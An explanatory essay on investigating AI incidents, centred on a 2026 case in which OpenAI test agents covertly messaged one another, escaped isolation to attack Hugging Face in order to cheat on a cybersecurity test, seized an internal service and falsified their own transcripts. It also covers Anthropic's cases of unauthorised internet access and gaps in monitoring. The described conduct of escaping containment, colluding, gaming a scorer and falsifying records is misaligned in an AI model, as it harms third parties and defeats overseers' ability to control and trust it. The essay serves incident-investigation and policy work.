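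An incident can go undetected until newer models have replaced the one involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised internet access during cybersecurity tests. One of the four cases happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, after releasing several newer models.

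Replacement can interfere with the other steps too. A company has less reason to publicise a fault in a product it no longer sells. Once the developer has withdrawn the model, investigators can't look for the cause by running it again and changing one condition at a time. The developer may treat the withdrawal as the fix, even if it trained the successor in the same way. If the successor passes the test that its predecessor failed, it may be safer or just better at recognising tests.

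### The Hugging Face incident

Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found ways to communicate and reach the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced for the test.

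| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and begin repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
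| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown intruder |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 30 July–16 August | Outside investigators spend six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
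| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models after another model gains limited internet access |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its new requirements |

Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened. The delay inside the company was longer, with eight weeks between the first observations in late May and the discovery on 20 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

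The repairs of early July show how a company can fix a fault without learning much from it. Staff closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by another route. The repairs had not made the agents less inclined to look for a way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that even after the attack, the company first saw it mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

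OpenAI admitted responsibility quickly once it knew, but was slower to give details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI would not say when it would provide it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in unusual detail. Two of them worked for METR, and the third, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

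They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement left out several questions that matter more for the next model:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it arose in training
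- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good.

The agreed period also ended on 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI originally planned a visit of two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts (records of what each agent did and thought) and soon had about 285, which later turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. After they pointed out that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts covering slightly more than 90%. They learned only on that last visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, which a report written after the planned two days would have missed.

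Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation needs to include running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour and searching the training data. METR expected that to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers, which were enough to establish much of what happened but not why training had produced a model that behaved this way.

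OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they admit this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about being invited.

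OpenAI's report covers a longer period, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of the employees'. So outsiders still don't know why staff decided on 27 June that the test could continue. Other companies could learn at least as much from that decision as from the software flaws.

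### Using AI to read the records

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents and checked what they could by hand.

These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and described one plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if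 it had.

The falsified entries, which appeared in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), made this worse. Those the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the test's automatic scoring rather than people, but skilful falsifications would be hard to find. Investigators therefore have to consider whether a model falsified its own record, a problem aviation investigators do not have with flight recorders.

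The report's best evidence is probably what people could check directly, such as the existence of the messages and the passages they read themselves. Its counts of how many agents had a particular motive are weaker. For example, a narrow search found that about 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria had earlier given about 50%.

Rapid replacement could help investigators, because a more reliable model could reread the same transcripts next year. They could also use a model from a different company to reduce the risk of collusion. This depends on OpenAI keeping the transcripts and giving outside investigators access again.

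### How aviation investigates accidents

Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, the country where an airliner crashes must open an investigation. Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish the final one within 12 months if possible. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the airlines and the regulator, often takes one to two years.

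| | Aviation | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| First official account | Preliminary report within 30 days | OpenAI's notice, 8 days after the attack ended |
| Full report | 12 months as a target, often longer | 44 days after the attack ended |
| Who sets the questions | The investigators | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Power to demand evidence | Yes; the NTSB can issue subpoenas | None |
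| Access to the machine | Investigators take custody of the wreckage | Main model unavailable |
| Follow-up | US transport department must answer NTSB recommendations within 90 days | OpenAI decides |

The NTSB can't order an airline to change anything, and it relies on manufacturers' engineers to explain their aircraft. So a company can help with an investigation without compromising it, as long as the company can't choose the questions, withhold evidence or end the visit.

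Investigators of AI incidents would need to work faster than aviation investigators do. An airliner design may fly for decades, so a finding that takes a year still applies to thousands of flights a day. In that year, an AI developer may replace its model several times. Even in aviation, a year can be too long. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash came just over four months after the first, when investigators had published only a preliminary report on the first.

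Aviation also learns from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others can report them. The OpenAI team that noticed agents' messages in May had seen something similar to a near miss. If the team had had a routine way to report it outside the team, the right people might have heard about it before July.

### Lessons that outlast the model

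Some findings about the incident probably became outdated quickly. The software flaws were specific to particular programs, and OpenAI told the maker of its package software about the flaws it had found there. OpenAI has also withdrawn the research model, which was unusually persistent. GPT-6 Sol began to replace GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 September, less than four weeks after the reports came out.

The training problem is likely to last longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training rewarded some of this behaviour because it helped agents complete their tasks. Another model trained on similar tasks with similar rewards could learn the same habits. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal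 model regained control of an OpenAI service by using material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI also stopped work on models derived from the research model, which suggests it didn't think the problem was confined to one set of weights.

The design of the test also contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A stronger model may solve some of them, but people will always give AI some impossible tasks. OpenAI is now training models to say when a task is broken, or to stop safely. This lesson would apply to a customer's office agent as much as to a research model.

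Anthropic's incidents support the same conclusion. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes that the four incidents involved four different models, but one outside partner had built all the test environments. Retiring any of the models would not have removed the cause.

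Findings about weaknesses in monitoring and organisation last longest, because a company could have the same weaknesses with any model. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. Its staff had seen warning signs but had no clear rule about whom to tell or when to stop a test.

### Checking that the changes work

Some of OpenAI's new rules apply automatically to successor models because they are tied to a level of capability. The company now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the staff on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

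OpenAI reports that its present monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the investigation, so a test on the same incident may overstate how well they work. The monitors also depend on models writing down what they intend.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the first pause on 18 August. At the end of that month OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while the company did smaller runs to see how its models behaved. Small runs may miss this particular problem, because it needed many agents working at once. Among n agents, the number of pairs that could make contact is

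n × (n − 1) / 2.

That is 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and about 50 million for 10,000. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in July.

Containment failed again in September, less than a month after the report on how to improve it, when another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, whereas in June it had let the test continue, so its response had improved more than its prevention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use that involved tools, and had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

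### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and the EU have each passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Narrow definition of an incident; reports stay confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Not in force in July 2026 |
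| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice gives 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably doesn't cover models that never reach the EU market |

It isn't clear whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face incident. Most of its categories of reportable incident require injury, death or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has called the incident a warning shot about losing control of AI, which supports reporting it, but a company's lawyers could argue that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scoring program. The EU's AI Act may have applied only to the 5% of agents that ran on a public model.

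The deadlines would have done little to speed up disclosure in this case, because OpenAI told the public one day after it made the connection, sooner than any of these rules would have required. All the deadlines start when a company discovers or confirms an incident, so they give companies no reason to look harder for incidents. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, yet it would not have been late under any of them.

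The contents of the reports matter more. Under SB 53, a report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not the exact model version. The EU code is better because it calls for the model involved, the chain of events and a root cause analysis. None of the three laws sets up an independent accident investigator. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary from May 2026, points out that no federal framework requires American companies to have their internal risks independently assessed.

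### What public databases record

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely largely on news reports, which tend to name a company and a product such as ChatGPT but not the specific model version. This is enough to count certain kinds of harm but not to tell whether a fault disappeared after an update, because the same product name may cover a dozen models. Public databases also rarely contain the instructions an agent received or the reasoning that led to its actions, since companies treat both as sensitive.

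METR's catalogue is closer to what an investigator needs. It began with 44 incidents from METR's review of agents used inside four companies. METR (2026) rates each incident for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it tried to hide. Ratings like these let researchers compare models' behaviour after the models are replaced. But the catalogue can include only what companies notice and agree to share, so a careful company may appear to have more incidents than a careless one.

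### Keeping retired models

Nobody can reproduce a model's failure unless the developer has kept the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment is valuable, and storing weights is cheap compared with training them.

Anthropic's promise to preserve models might not cover the cases that matter here. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a company with a promise worded like Anthropic's could argue that such use wasn't "significant". Anthropic's own January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and preserving the released version wouldn't help an investigator much if the early one were gone.

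OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, so someone may still be able to run the model one day. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access, because running the model again in a poorly isolated environment might repeat the attack. Investigators could run it in a secure laboratory with no outside connections, perhaps at a government institute. They would also need the software around the model, including the test, its instructions and the service the agents used to communicate.

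American aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody of them. The three AI laws contain no similar duty to keep a model after an incident. Legislators could fairly easily require that the exact snapshot, its instructions and its transcripts be kept for, say, five years.

### Fast learning or good fortune

OpenAI learned quickly by historical standards. Accidents with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine continued for 19 months while its manufacturer denied that it could give an overdose. OpenAI accepted responsibility within a day of connecting its model to the Hugging Face breach, published a full account five weeks later and changed its training rules by the end of the year. Hugging Face's chief executive praised its cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

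Much of this may have depended on luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July, and that activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have noticed. But this luck was probably not decisive, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would have had a good chance of tracing the attack.

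Investigators were lucky that the agents left a readable record, describing their plans in fairly plain language and seldom trying to hide them from people. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios in November that some newer internal models hide their reasoning. If that is true, investigators may have much less evidence to work with next time.

The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood, and invited them back twice when their evidence was incomplete. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, which can legally compel people to hand over evidence, but a criminal inquiry looks for offences and doesn't have to publish anything that would help other developers. The embedded evaluators who have since started work at OpenAI may hear of the next incident sooner, but they too are there by agreement. A less cooperative company could have issued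 a short notice on 21 July, cut off access to the model and said nothing else, and it isn't clear that any American law would have required more.
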